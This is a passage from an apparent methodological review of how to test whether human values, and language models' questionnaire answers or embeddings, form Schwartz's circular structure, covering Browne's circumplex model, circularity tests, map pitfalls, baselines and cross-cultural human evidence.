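The eight scales with three harmonics leave 28 − 7 − 8 − 3 = 10 degrees of freedom. Ten values with three harmonics leave 23, and twenty values leave 148. Five variables with one harmonic leave 10 − 4 − 5 − 1 = 0. The model then has as many adjustable quantities as correlations to fit, so it will normally reproduce the matrix perfectly whatever the data. Chi-square cannot test the fit, and RMSEA is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. This can arise in practice, because one proposed system of values for language models has five factors. Imposing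 equal spacing and equal communality restores eight degrees of freedom and makes a test possible.

Even with plenty of degrees of freedom, the unrestricted model can fit data that contain no circle. In the earlier example of eight variables in four unordered pairs, the correlation might be 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between pairs. The model can place the pairs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with both members of a pair at the same point, every ζ² equal to 0.6, and weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The sum in brackets is then 1 within a pair and 1/3 at both 90 and 180 degrees, so the predicted correlations are exactly 0.6 and 0.2. RMSEA is 0 and CFI is 1, although each pair is equally similar to the other three. The problem would show in the estimated angles, because the variables sit at only four points, and in the weights, because they make similarity no lower at 180 degrees than at 90. The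 strict form would fail because it requires all neighbours to be equally similar.

The unrestricted model doesn't test the predicted order either. It places each variable wherever it fits best, and it can fit very well with benevolence next to power. Researchers have to read the order from the estimated angles, and the program's search for those angles can favour the theory. According to Girard, Zimmermann and Wright (2026), in *Analysis and Visualization of Circular Data*, the circumplex package starts its search from the theoretical angles, their mirror image and four patterns of small offsets from them. This search can miss a better solution with the variables in other positions, so the package also tries extra starting points, including some with pairs of variables swapped. It prints a note if one leads to a better fit, but still reports the original solution. In the developers' simulations,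 the better-fitting alternatives were on average further from the true angles. A researcher who doesn't know whether a language model's values follow Schwartz's order would do well to start the search from many random orders too.

### Telling a circle from clusters and ellipses

Several simpler tests address the problem of variables bunched at a few points. Acton and Revelle's 2004 paper is mainly a trial of ten such tests on artificial data, for which the right answer was known. In half of the data sets the variables lay all the way round a circle, and in the other half they lay only at the four ends of two crossed axes, which psychologists call simple structure. Acton and Revelle also varied whether the two axes were equally strong, since unequal axes turn a circle into an ellipse. They varied the number of people (150 or 600), the number of variables (64 or 128), whether they rotated the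 axes, whether they centred each person's scores, and whether there was a general factor, which pushes all the answers up or down together. They made two data sets for every combination, 384 in all.

Each test starts from a factor analysis, which gives every variable a position on two axes. Five of the ten worked:

- The Gap Test measures how much the gaps between neighbouring variables vary. Evenly spread variables have equal gaps, while bunched ones have many tiny gaps and a few large ones.
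- The Fisher Test divides the standard deviation of the variables' distances from the centre by their mean. It distinguishes a circle from an ellipse but can't detect bunching, since four tight clusters can all be equally far from the centre.
- The Rotation Test turns the axes in small steps and checks at each step how unevenly the variables load on the two axes. With four clusters the answer changes a lot, because at some angles the axes run through the clusters and at others they run between them. With a circle it hardly changes.
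- Variance Test 2 also turns the axes, and follows how much the variables differ in the share of their explained variance that falls on the first axis.
- The Minkowski Test uses an unusual measure of length to detect the same thing. It correlated at 0.99 with the Rotation Test, so it adds almost nothing to it.

The other five were ineffective: the Squared Loadings Index, the Gap* Test, the Gap Difference Test, the Cosine Difference Test and Variance Test 1. The Gap Difference and Cosine Difference tests compare each variable's angle with its ideal position. They probably failed because a factor analysis can return its axes at any rotation, so all the angles may be off by the same amount even if the circle is perfect.

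Centring each person's scores, which Acton and Revelle call deviation scoring, made most of the working tests much better. Their 2002 paper gives the power of each test, meaning how often it detects the structure it was designed for, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | What it detects | Power with raw scores | Power with centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Equal axes | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gap | Variables spread around the circle | 0.31 | 0.50 |
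| Rotation | Variables spread around the circle | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Variance Test 2 | Variables spread around the circle | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Minkowski | Variables spread around the circle | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Centring matters because of the general factor. If all the variables rise and fall together, that shared movement is likely to take up one of the first two factors, and the test then no longer examines the plane of the circle. Centring removes the shared movement and has little effect if there is none. Without centring, four clusters could even pass Variance Test 2 as a circle. Raw text embeddings also share a large common component, so they are likely to have the same problem.

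In their current form, these tests are hard to apply to Schwartz's values. Girard and colleagues recalculated the cut-offs for eight scales, and their package gives no interpretation for any other number, so a researcher with 10, 19 or 20 values has to simulate new cut-offs. The Personality Project's *Testing Circumplex Structure* provides R code for generating circles, ellipses and simple structures with any suitable number of variables. However, its version of the Gap Test leaves out the last gap, which closes the circle. Without it, eight variables spaced evenly along a quarter of a circle would get a perfect score, so anyone who uses the code should add it.

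### Flat maps

Many studies of values plot their data before fitting a model, or instead of fitting one. Three plotting techniques are common, and each can produce a convincing circle even when the data have no circular structure.

Principal components analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. The first two directions make a flat map, and the share of variance they capture shows how much the map leaves out. In *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, the first two components captured 77.1% of the variance of eight scales. With eight unrelated scales, they would capture 25%, plus a little more by chance, so two dimensions describe these data well. But two dimensions would describe four clusters on crossed axes equally well. Where a general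 factor is strong, the first component will often be that factor, and the circle, if there is one, will be in the second and third.

Multidimensional scaling moves points around on a flat sheet until the distances between them match the similarities as closely as possible. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations* points out that this tests a weaker hypothesis than Browne's model, since it requires only that two dimensions are enough. The method can also produce a ring when the data have no circular structure. Ten unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so all the pairs are about equally far apart. Ten equidistant points can't be drawn on a flat sheet, so the program typically spreads them over a disc or ring. If the variables instead lie along a line, and those far apart all have about the same low similarity, the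 map bends the line into a horseshoe, which looks like a circle with a gap.

t-SNE is a technique for drawing maps of large collections of vectors. It tries to keep close neighbours together and largely gives up on long distances. It can show that benevolence and universalism are close, but the distance it draws between power and universalism has little meaning, and a claim about opposite values depends on exactly such distances. The picture also changes with the random starting position and with a setting for how many neighbours each point should have. With only 10 or 20 points it is a poor choice.

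### Matching a map to the ideal circle

Rozen and colleagues align each language model's map with the human one before comparing them. They use Procrustes matching, which rotates, flips and, in some versions, shifts and resizes one map until it is as close as possible to the other.

Strus and colleagues test predicted positions by turning each predicted angle into a sine and a cosine, rotating the observed map towards that target and calculating congruence coefficients, where 1 is a perfect match. They treat 0.85 as acceptable and 0.95 as excellent. For a single variable on a two-dimensional map, the coefficient is the cosine of the angle between its observed and predicted positions, so 0.95 allows an error of 18 degrees and 0.85 an error of 32 degrees. With 20 values placed 18 degrees apart, a value could take its neighbour's position and still score about 0.95. The overall coefficient can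 hide larger errors. In one analysis by Strus and colleagues, it was above 0.95 even though one trait, disinhibition, was about 40 degrees from its predicted position.

Because the matching uses the rotation that fits best, even random maps get a positive score, so zero is the wrong baseline. By a rough calculation, the best overall congruence averages about 0.36 for ten points at random angles on a circle and 0.26 for twenty. The result of Strus and colleagues, with 18 variables, is far higher. A good match is much more likely to arise by chance when there are few points. Four evenly spaced points in a random order match the predicted circle perfectly one time in three, and five points do so one time in 12.

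The remedy is to shuffle the names on the observed map many times, repeat the matching each time, and count how often a shuffled map fits as well as the real one. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* shows why such a baseline matters in a different setting. Men's and women's interests tend to differ, so the profiles of a randomly chosen man and woman should have a slightly negative correlation. An earlier study had found an average correlation of 0.11 between mothers' and fathers' interests, which was not significantly different from zero but could still be a sign of real similarity when compared with a negative baseline. The researchers therefore compared the real families with 1,000 sets of artificial families made by random pairing.

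### Sample size without a sample

Fitting Browne's model requires a sample size, which for a questionnaire is the number of respondents. A matrix of cosines between a language model's value directions has no equivalent number, but the programs will accept any figure the researcher enters. The table shows how the results for the example above would change if the researcher entered different sample sizes for the same matrix.

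| Stated sample size | Chi-square (10 df) | p | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.74 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,166 (the real one) | 81.2 | < 0.0001 | 0.078 | 0.984 |
| 4,096 | 285 | < 0.0001 | 0.082 | 0.983 |

The same matrix passes the chi-square test only if the stated sample size is below about 260. RMSEA and CFI stabilize at large sample sizes, but at small ones they can also make a mediocre fit look perfect.

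The chi-square test assumes independent observations from a normal distribution, so the number of coordinates in each vector is hard to justify as the sample size. The coordinates take the place of people in the calculation, but they need not be independent or normal. Listing every coordinate twice would double the supposed sample size without changing any of the cosines. The number of example texts is no better, because the cosines are computed from averages over the texts, and the chi-square formula doesn't describe how such averages vary.

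A researcher can count the runs in which a language model answers a questionnaire, but can also produce as many as the budget allows, and runs that share a prompt resemble each other. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* deals with a milder form of this problem in psychology, adjusting its fit statistics because members of one family are not independent respondents.

Centring also makes the matrix of cosines singular, meaning it has no inverse, because the 20 centred value directions add up to zero and any one of them follows from the other 19. The usual fitting method doesn't work on a singular matrix, and Girard and colleagues require a non-singular one. One solution is to fit the model to the uncentred cosines and let b₀ account for what all the directions have in common.

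Without a real sample size, the fit can still describe the data. The estimated angles remain useful, and so does the standardized root mean squared residual (SRMR), which summarises the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations and doesn't depend on the sample size once the estimates are fixed. The SRMR is 0.042 in the students' data. To judge whether an SRMR is good, the researcher needs a baseline, and the right one depends on the model. If the angles are fixed at their theoretical positions, the researcher can shuffle the value names and compare the resulting fits with the original. Shuffling doesn't work when the angles are free, because each variable keeps its angle under its new name and the fit stays the same. The comparison then has to be with other vectors, such as directions computed from randomly labelled texts.

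Another approach correlates the distances between vectors with distances on the predicted circle, without fitting a model. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) does this for emotions in text embeddings. For one pretrained model, the correlation averaged 0.57 over four data sets. Training the model to pull texts with the same emotion together made the emotions much easier to separate into clusters, but lowered the correlation to 0.32. Training it to arrange emotions in a circle raised the correlation to 0.76, but made the clusters slightly worse. Vectors can therefore separate categories well but fit a circle poorly.

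A researcher can test how stable a model's circle is by resampling the texts used to compute the value directions. In each round, the researcher draws a new set of texts, recomputes the directions and their cosines, and refits the circle. The spread of the estimated angles shows how much they depend on the particular texts, an uncertainty that can't be estimated from a made-up sample size.

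## How well human data form a circle

Until 2004, nearly all the evidence that human values form a circle came from maps that researchers judged by eye. They asked people to rate many specific values, correlated the ratings, used multidimensional scaling to plot the values in two dimensions, and looked at whether the values fell into the predicted regions. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, describe support of this kind from more than 60 countries. Later statistical tests have been less favourable, showing the predicted order in some populations but only two broad groups of values in others.

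### Maps from many countries

Large samples often produce the predicted map. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* reports that scaling confirmed the circle of ten values among 10,439 people in Poland. In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 values and tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries. The maps largely supported the predicted order.

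But researchers have a lot of freedom in making such a map. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, they could draw straight or curved boundaries between values, as long as the boundaries did not cross. They also started the scaling program from 19 equally spaced points in the theoretical order, which favours the theory. Even so, only 12 of the 19 values ended up in their theoretical positions. Hedonism and stimulation had changed places, conformity to rules was next to universalism, and the two kinds of benevolence had changed places with universalism and security.

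Results from the same people can also depend on the method of analysis. Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*, analysed a representative sample of 1,896 Germans by scaling, by factor analysis of raw scores and by factor analysis of centred scores. Two dimensions were enough each time, but the arrangement of the ten values differed between methods, and none confirmed Schwartz's circle. The researchers still considered the broader dimensions usable.

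### Three statistical tests

Schwartz and Boehnke tested the circle on 10,857 people from 27 countries, in two sets of 23 samples. They used confirmatory factor analysis, fixing the correlations between values to follow a pattern worked out in advance. Both sets supported a modified quasi-circumplex, in which the values keep their predicted order but are unevenly spaced, over a simple circumplex. But they pooled the samples, so the result describes an average across countries, and the values may not form a circle in every country.

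In *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values*, Perrinjaquet, Furrer and colleagues (2007) applied the same approach and Browne's model to a French and a Swiss sample. They found little support even for the looser form, although scaling maps seem to validate the structure. The main problem was that some values correlated too strongly for the questionnaire to tell them apart, which makes their order on the circle close to arbitrary.

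The largest test is a meta-analysis by Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, which collected 318 correlation matrices for the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The matrices differed too much to pool, so the researchers sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations and fitted Browne's model to each, leaving spacing and radius free. In the table, the lowest correlation is the model's estimate for exact opposites on the circle, after allowing for measurement error. The second RMSEA column is a recalculation explained below.

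| Cluster | Matrices | Published RMSEA | RMSEA with total sample | Lowest correlation | Main departures from the predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic students | 36 | – | – | −1.00 | Security between tradition and conformity |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 43 | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.11 | Two blocks of values |
| Culturally mixed | 36 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.32 | Two blocks, with three values out of place |
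| Latin European and Latin American students | 47 | 0.046 | 0.068 | −0.11 | None, but tradition and conformity far apart |
| Other European studies | 35 | 0.094 | 0.103 | −0.03 | Security between tradition and benevolence |
| German-speaking and Nordic, mostly European Social Survey | 50 | 0.057 | 0.062 | −0.20 | Self-direction between hedonism and stimulation |
| Latin European and English-speaking | 54 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.04 | Self-direction between hedonism and stimulation |
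| English-speaking and Latin American, mostly older survey | 17 | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.62 | All values in one half of the circle; power and security out of place |

Steinmetz and colleagues judge that three clusters fit well statistically and theoretically: the Latin European and Latin American students, the German-speaking and Nordic cluster, and the Latin European and English-speaking cluster. Together these clusters contain 151 of the 318 matrices. Self-direction is misplaced in two of these clusters, but the error is minor because self-direction, hedonism and stimulation are so close together that their confidence intervals overlap.

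The published RMSEAs probably make the fit look better than it is. They match the published chi-squares only if they were calculated with the average sample size per matrix instead of the cluster's total. In the cluster with an RMSEA of 0.000, the average is about 316 people and the total is 17,077. With the total, the same misfit gives an RMSEA of 0.049, and this is the only cluster that still meets the researchers' threshold of 0.06. After this recalculation, the clusters with the predicted order still fit better than those with two blocks.

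One of the two blocks contains the openness and self-enhancement values, which concern the person, and the other contains the conservation and self-transcendence values, which mostly concern other people and society. Two of the well-fitting clusters show a milder version of this split, with unusually wide gaps between power and security and between stimulation and universalism, where the two blocks would meet. Human spacing is therefore uneven in a fairly consistent way. The meta-analysis did not test equal radius, since Schwartz never claimed it.

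Culture alone does not explain which matrices form a circle, since Eastern European studies appear both in a cluster with two blocks and in one close to the predicted order. The questionnaire probably matters too. The cluster with every value in one half of the circle relies most on the older Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate abstract values as guiding principles. The well-fitting clusters mostly use the later Portrait Values Questionnaire.

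### Critics and Schwartz's replies

Critics have objected to the even spacing and equal radius of the usual drawing. Schwartz told Steinmetz and colleagues personally that the theory claims only a circular order. A circular order allows wide gaps, but it doesn't explain the clusters that form two blocks or one half-circle, which make up 96 of the 318 matrices and have the wrong order.

The overlap between neighbouring values is a harder objection. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, acknowledge that early tests of the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey had trouble separating the ten values. Some researchers therefore merged neighbouring values, which makes it impossible to study what each one predicts. Schwartz can fairly reply that neighbours on a continuum should overlap, but this makes the exact order of the ten values harder to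 test and gives more weight to the four higher-order values. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, including Schwartz, 2014) uses confirmatory factor analysis to study the refined list of values as a hierarchy, with narrow values grouped under broader ones.

In reply to critics who use factor analysis, Schwartz argues that the exploratory kind, which specifies no structure in advance, is unsuitable for finding a circle because its first factor mostly reflects how people use the rating scale. This may explain why some studies using raw scores found no circle. But Hinz and colleagues also failed to find one with centred scores and with scaling.

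### Why researchers centre people's scores

Centring removes each person's general tendency to rate values high or low. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) report uncentred correlations between the ten values in six samples. Between 76% and 100% of these were positive. In the largest sample, 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, the correlations averaged 0.27 and ranged from −0.04 to 0.57. Schwartz recommends centring partly because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and so on how important a value is relative to the others.

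A simplified calculation shows how centring lowers the correlations between values. Suppose all ten values vary equally and each has an average correlation of 0.27 with the other nine. Including each value's correlation of 1 with itself raises the average to (1 + 9 × 0.27)/10, or 0.343. Centring then turns a correlation r into (r − 0.343)/(1 − 0.343), so the highest correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.35, the average from 0.27 to −0.11, and the lowest from −0.04 to −0.58.

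After centring, two values that were almost unrelated look strongly opposed, even though the answers are the same. The order of the correlations doesn't change, so in this idealised case the relabelling test would give the same correspondence index for raw and centred scores. In real data, some values correlate more with the rest than others do, so centring can also change the order.

Centring may also explain the odd results for the Nordic students. In that cluster, 27 of the 45 correlations were negative, the lowest estimated correlation was −1.00, and the program could not invert the matrix, so there is no RMSEA. Correlations of centred scores would produce all three results, so some studies in the cluster may have supplied correlations of that kind.

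Centring the scores makes the circle on a map rounder. Borg and Bardi measured each map's misfit, called stress, then measured it again with the values forced onto a perfect circle. In the European sample, forcing the circle raised stress from 0.038 to 0.101 with raw scores, but only from 0.039 to 0.045 with centred scores. The other five samples showed the same pattern. Equal radius is therefore a reasonable description of centred human data, at least on a flat map.

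Borg and Bardi nevertheless argue against routine centring, because a person's average rating may be meaningful. People who gave higher ratings overall were more likely to say that they had a sense of direction in life (r = 0.22). Centring cut the correlation between self-direction and this sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. It also strengthened the negative correlation between tradition and good health from −0.10 to −0.22, making traditional people seem less healthy than their raw answers suggest. These are good reasons to keep the average when predicting other things about a person, but they matter less for the shape of the circle, since the average rating is almost identical to the first principal component (correlations of 0.978 to 0.995) and the circle lies in the dimensions after it.

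### Circles within one person

Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts between values within a single person's life, so correlations across people are only indirect evidence for his explanation. But the circle also predicts how one person will rank the values. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* gives the example of someone who ranks stimulation first. That person should rank hedonism and self-direction next, then achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, and finally tradition, conformity and security.

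Unfolding tests whether human values form a circle by placing people and values as points on the same map. It tries to put each value closer to the people who rate it highly, and doesn't require the values to form a circle. Borg and Bardi applied it to the raw ratings in five of their samples and needed three dimensions. The values lay almost entirely in one plane, with at most 6% of their variance outside it, and formed a circle that largely followed Schwartz's order. The four higher-order values were in the right places in every sample. The third dimension mainly showed how high each person's ratings were overall.

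The agreement between this circle and the one across people is unsurprising because, as Borg and Bardi point out, if people's ratings follow the unfolding model, the correlations across people must form the corresponding map. But a circle in the correlations does not prove that individuals have one.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, which collected reports on 13,873 actions from 374 people as they went about their lives. The values behind these actions reproduced the circle only when people had chosen the actions freely. This fits Schwartz's explanation well, since a conflict between values should matter most when a person has a choice.

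In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) compared people's general priorities with the values in their everyday actions. They examined both across people and within each person, which gave four structures. Their three partly overlapping samples had 449, 293 and 218 adults. All four structures were stable over time and roughly consistent with the circle, with some deviations in each. The researchers consider everyday actions within one person the most accurate test of the theory.

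Changes in a person's values over time also fit the circle. In the four longitudinal studies reported in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, when one value became more important to a person, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell.

### Judging what values mean

People can also judge how similar two values are without rating how much they care about either. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to do this across seven studies (*Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*). They made a map from the judgements in each study, rotated it towards Schwartz's model and calculated how closely the two matched, with 1 being a perfect match.

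| Task | People | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten values | 111 British, 69 Brazilian | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten values | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the four higher-order values | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place 57 specific values on Schwartz's two axes | 167 British, 86 Brazilian | 0.73, 0.72 |
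| Sort 57 specific values into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange 57 specific values on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

Every match was statistically significant, but Coelho and colleagues tested only for the four higher-order values, giving all the values in one group the same target position. A high match therefore supports the two oppositions but is little evidence about the order of values within a group. Two of the tasks also gave participants Schwartz's higher-order values or axes, so the sorting and screen tasks, which did not, are better evidence that people think of values this way unprompted.

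The map from the sorting task had one main dimension, with openness and self-enhancement values at one end and conservation and self-transcendence values at the other. Steinmetz and colleagues found the same two blocks in part of their data. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the sorting task produced this pattern because some participants made only a few piles, which loses finer distinctions. The screen task allowed such distinctions, and 90 of its 152 participants produced an arrangement that matched Schwartz's model better than chance. More educated participants tended to match the model better (r = 0.28).

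The 152 people in the screen task also rated how important each value was to them. The map of meanings and the map of importance matched at 0.74, so they share about 55% of the variation in position. The researchers drew the importance map with restrictions taken from earlier work on the theory, which may have improved the match. An earlier experiment cited by Coelho and colleagues compared individual pairs of values and found a much weaker correlation, −0.26, between similarity of meaning and difference in importance. Meaning and importance therefore agree much better on the broad layout of values than on particular pairs.

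This third circle is the fairest comparison for text embeddings, which also represent meaning. A model that answers a questionnaire as many different personas should instead be compared with correlations across people.

### What score to expect from a model

There seems to be no published correspondence index for human ratings of Schwartz's ten values, but one can be calculated for idealized versions of the patterns in the meta-analysis. In two of the well-fitting clusters, self-direction and stimulation are swapped. For a perfect, evenly spaced circle with that swap, 678 of the 800 predictions hold, 16 fail and 106 are ties, which gives an index of 0.83. Real human data with this order would probably score lower because of noise and uneven spacing.

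If ten values form two blocks of five, with the same high similarity for every pair within a block and the same low similarity for every pair across blocks, then 360 predictions hold, 60 fail and 380 are ties, so the index is 0.38. Ten values can form two blocks of five in 126 ways, and only five of these score as well, which gives p = 5/126, or about 0.04. A language model with an index near 0.4 could therefore pass the relabelling test even if it only separates personal from social values.

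For Browne's model, the recalculated RMSEAs of 0.05 to 0.10 are a realistic range for human data on ten values. A language model's questionnaire answers could therefore have an RMSEA above the usual 0.08 threshold and still fit a circle about as well as the answers of many human populations.

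## Models' questionnaire answers and value judgments

Correlations between values can be measured only if respondents differ, so researchers who question language models usually create those differences with prompts. Rozen and colleagues compared five types of prompt on six models and found that the type of prompt affected the result more than the choice of model did. Prompts that name one of Schwartz's values produced the most human-like structure.

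### Three hundred runs in place of three hundred people

The six models were GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. All are now old, so the exact scores may not hold for current models. For each type of prompt, each model went through 300 separate conversations, rating all 57 descriptions in each one. The team ran the whole experiment twice, once at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and once at temperature 0.7, which adds some randomness.

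The prompts were of the five kinds described earlier: the plain questionnaire, a name, demographic details such as a job and a hobby, a persona written by the model, and a value anchor, which names one thing the person is devoted to. The name prompts used 300 combinations of title and surname, 60 from each of five ethnic groups. One persona was a marketing manager, aged 25, who cares a great deal about her career and enjoys seeing her friends and family. A typical anchor is "being ambitious and successful".

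The anchor phrases come from a different questionnaire based on the same theory, so they resemble the descriptions the model rates but don't repeat them. There are 20 anchors, one for each of the 19 values and one for animal welfare. If the team spread the 300 runs evenly, it used each anchor 15 times, and those 15 runs would be almost identical at temperature 0. The anchored population therefore contains not many more than 20 different respondents, and a significance test that assumes 300 would overstate the evidence.

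For comparison, Rozen and colleagues used the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

### Averages and correlations

With most prompts, the models ranked values in roughly the same order as people do. The rank correlation with the human averages was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, and between 0.75 and 0.85 when the prompt included value anchors. The main exception was GPT-4 with the plain prompt, which ranked conformity to rules first (people rank it 16th) and caring for people close to oneself 18th (people rank it first). Models prompted with value anchors exaggerated some human preferences. For example, Gemini's average centred score for tolerance was 1.93, compared with 0.37 for people.

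The correlations between values were much harder to reproduce. The table gives the misfit (lower is better) between each model's map and the human map at temperature 0.7, after rotation to the best match.

| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic details | Persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
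| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The misfits for value anchors agree with the correlations that Rozen and colleagues report between the maps (0.87 to 0.95) if misfit is one minus the squared correlation. On that assumption, we can estimate how some simple patterns would score against an evenly spaced circle and use those scores as a baseline.

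| Pattern | Misfit with 19 values | Misfit with ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Values in random positions | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Two blocks, personal and social | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The four higher-order values in the right places, with no order inside them | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perfect circle | 0 | 0 |

With 19 values, about one random map in 20 would have a misfit below 0.8. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B with the plain prompt are therefore no better than chance, while all the other results in the first table are better than chance. Several of the name, demographic and persona results are close to what two blocks of values would give. The value anchor results are much better, but for GPT-4, Llama 8B and Gemma 27B they are only about as good as four groups with no finer order would give. Gemini, Llama 70B and Gemma 9B, with misfits of 0.10 or 0.11, probably have some of the finer order. These comparisons are approximate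 because the human map is not perfectly even, and the team ran no formal test of circular order that could settle the question.

A model can rank values much as people do yet show poor correlations between them, because only the correlations depend on differences between respondents. When GPT-4 answered under different names at temperature 0, six values had the same average, 0.66 after centring. It probably gave all six nearly the top rating whatever the name, which leaves little variation to correlate. For Gemma 2 27B with the plain prompt at temperature 0, the scores for some values did not vary at all, so their correlations were undefined.

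### How one named value can produce a whole circle

Rozen and colleagues looked at how an anchor changes the ratings of the other values. For each anchored run, they arranged the scores of the 19 values by distance from the anchored one, then averaged the resulting profiles over all anchors. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours also scored high, and scores fell with distance. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the curve looked like a sine wave.

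Trigonometry shows why this produces circular correlations. Suppose that an anchor at angle a changes the score of the value at angle θ by cos(θ − a), so the anchored value rises most and its opposite falls most. As the anchor moves evenly around the circle, the scores of two values separated by an angle d follow the same wave shifted by d, and the correlation between two such waves is cos d. Neighbours among 19 values would correlate at 0.95, values at right angles at 0 and exact opposites at −1. The whole matrix follows from this cosine curve and the even spread of anchors, without any respondent having to weigh one value against another.

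The prompt alone cannot produce a circle. If a model raised only the anchored value and left the other 18 unchanged, every pair of values would have the same correlation, −1/18. A circle depends on which other values the model raises along with the anchored one.

But a model can produce a circle with surprisingly little information about how the values are related. Suppose it raises the anchored value and its two immediate neighbours by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Neighbours then correlate at 0.60, values two steps apart at 0.21, and all more distant pairs at −0.19. Values three steps apart have the same correlation as opposites, yet the standard scaling method would still place the values in a perfect, evenly spaced circle. The correspondence index would be only 0.42, since most of the predictions would be ties. Such a pattern may explain why Gemma 2 9B had one of the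 best misfit scores even though its curve was not a sine wave.

Rozen and colleagues see the result as a sign that models have a deeper, implicit understanding of human value structure. A simpler explanation is that the model knows which values go together and fills in the rest once the prompt has named one. Both explanations predict the curve, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Some of the model's knowledge could even be about which words go together, since the anchors for benevolence and universal concern both contain "caring" and both security anchors contain "safe".

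The prompts that name no value are a better test, and their results are mixed. With Gemma 2, names and demographic details gave a fit nearly as good as value anchors did, or slightly better. With GPT-4, personas did as well as anchors, but a persona who is passionate about her career comes close to naming achievement, and hobbies such as volunteer work and going to church also hint at values. Surnames contain no such description, so Gemma's result with names (0.12 for the smaller model) is the study's strongest evidence that a model can produce the structure when the prompt names no value. The same prompt gave a worse fit (0.57) for Gemini and Llama 8B, so this is not a general ability of the models tested.

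Whether the model sees the descriptions one at a time or all at once matters less. For the Llama models, the misfit with value anchors was between 0.14 and 0.18 when the team gave them one description at a time, and between 0.10 and 0.18 when it gave them the whole questionnaire. The circle therefore doesn't depend on the model seeing all 57 descriptions before it answers.

### Longer value descriptions and simulated populations

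*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) extended the method to seven open models, including Qwen3-235B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Its prompts describe each of Schwartz's ten values more fully. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentions status, prestige, and control over people and resources. The models answered a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire 100 times per prompt, at temperature 0.7.

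The researchers then combined the answers into populations. The simplest gives each of the ten value prompts an equal share. Three others use human data from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* on how many people put each value first. In those data, about 53% of people have no single dominant value. One population leaves this group out, another spreads it evenly over the ten values, and the third represents it with the model's answers without any value prompt. A fifth population gives more weight to the prompts under which a model's own correlations were most like those of humans.

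The scaling maps of all seven models looked circular. The similarity score is 100 times one minus the misfit. On this scale, four groups in the right places with no order inside them would score about 82, and random positions would score about 17. Populations with equal shares scored 79.4 on average, and the best population, which used the unprompted model for people without a dominant value, scored 82.8. Individual scores ranged from 71 to 88.

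Yehudai and colleagues call this a high correlation with human data, and it is far better than chance, but a model that reproduced only the four higher-order values and their oppositions would score about the same. They conclude that human-like proportions of respondents help, which is plausible, though the gain over equal shares is only three or four points. Models differed more from one another, with averages from 74 for GPT-OSS-20B to 87 for Mixtral, and neither size nor general ability predicted these differences well.

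The researchers also tested whether value prompts change answers to other questionnaires as values do in people. For each model, they correlated the ten values with measures such as everyday behaviour, personality and choice of charitable causes, then compared the resulting table with the human one. The average match was 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.64 for personality, but only 0.45 for choice of charitable causes and 0.39 for helpfulness towards others. So value prompts also affect answers to questionnaires that don't measure values. The p-values are less informative. The researchers resampled the simulated answers 100 times and tested whether the average correlation differed from zero, and more resampling would make almost any difference significant.

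### Five factors from free text

A rating scale is an artificial way to ask a chatbot about values. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, worked from free text and did not assume Schwartz's list of values. They collected value words from a large body of model output and removed near-duplicates, which left 123. For each word they wrote a question in which a user asks for advice, then used language models to score the values in the replies.

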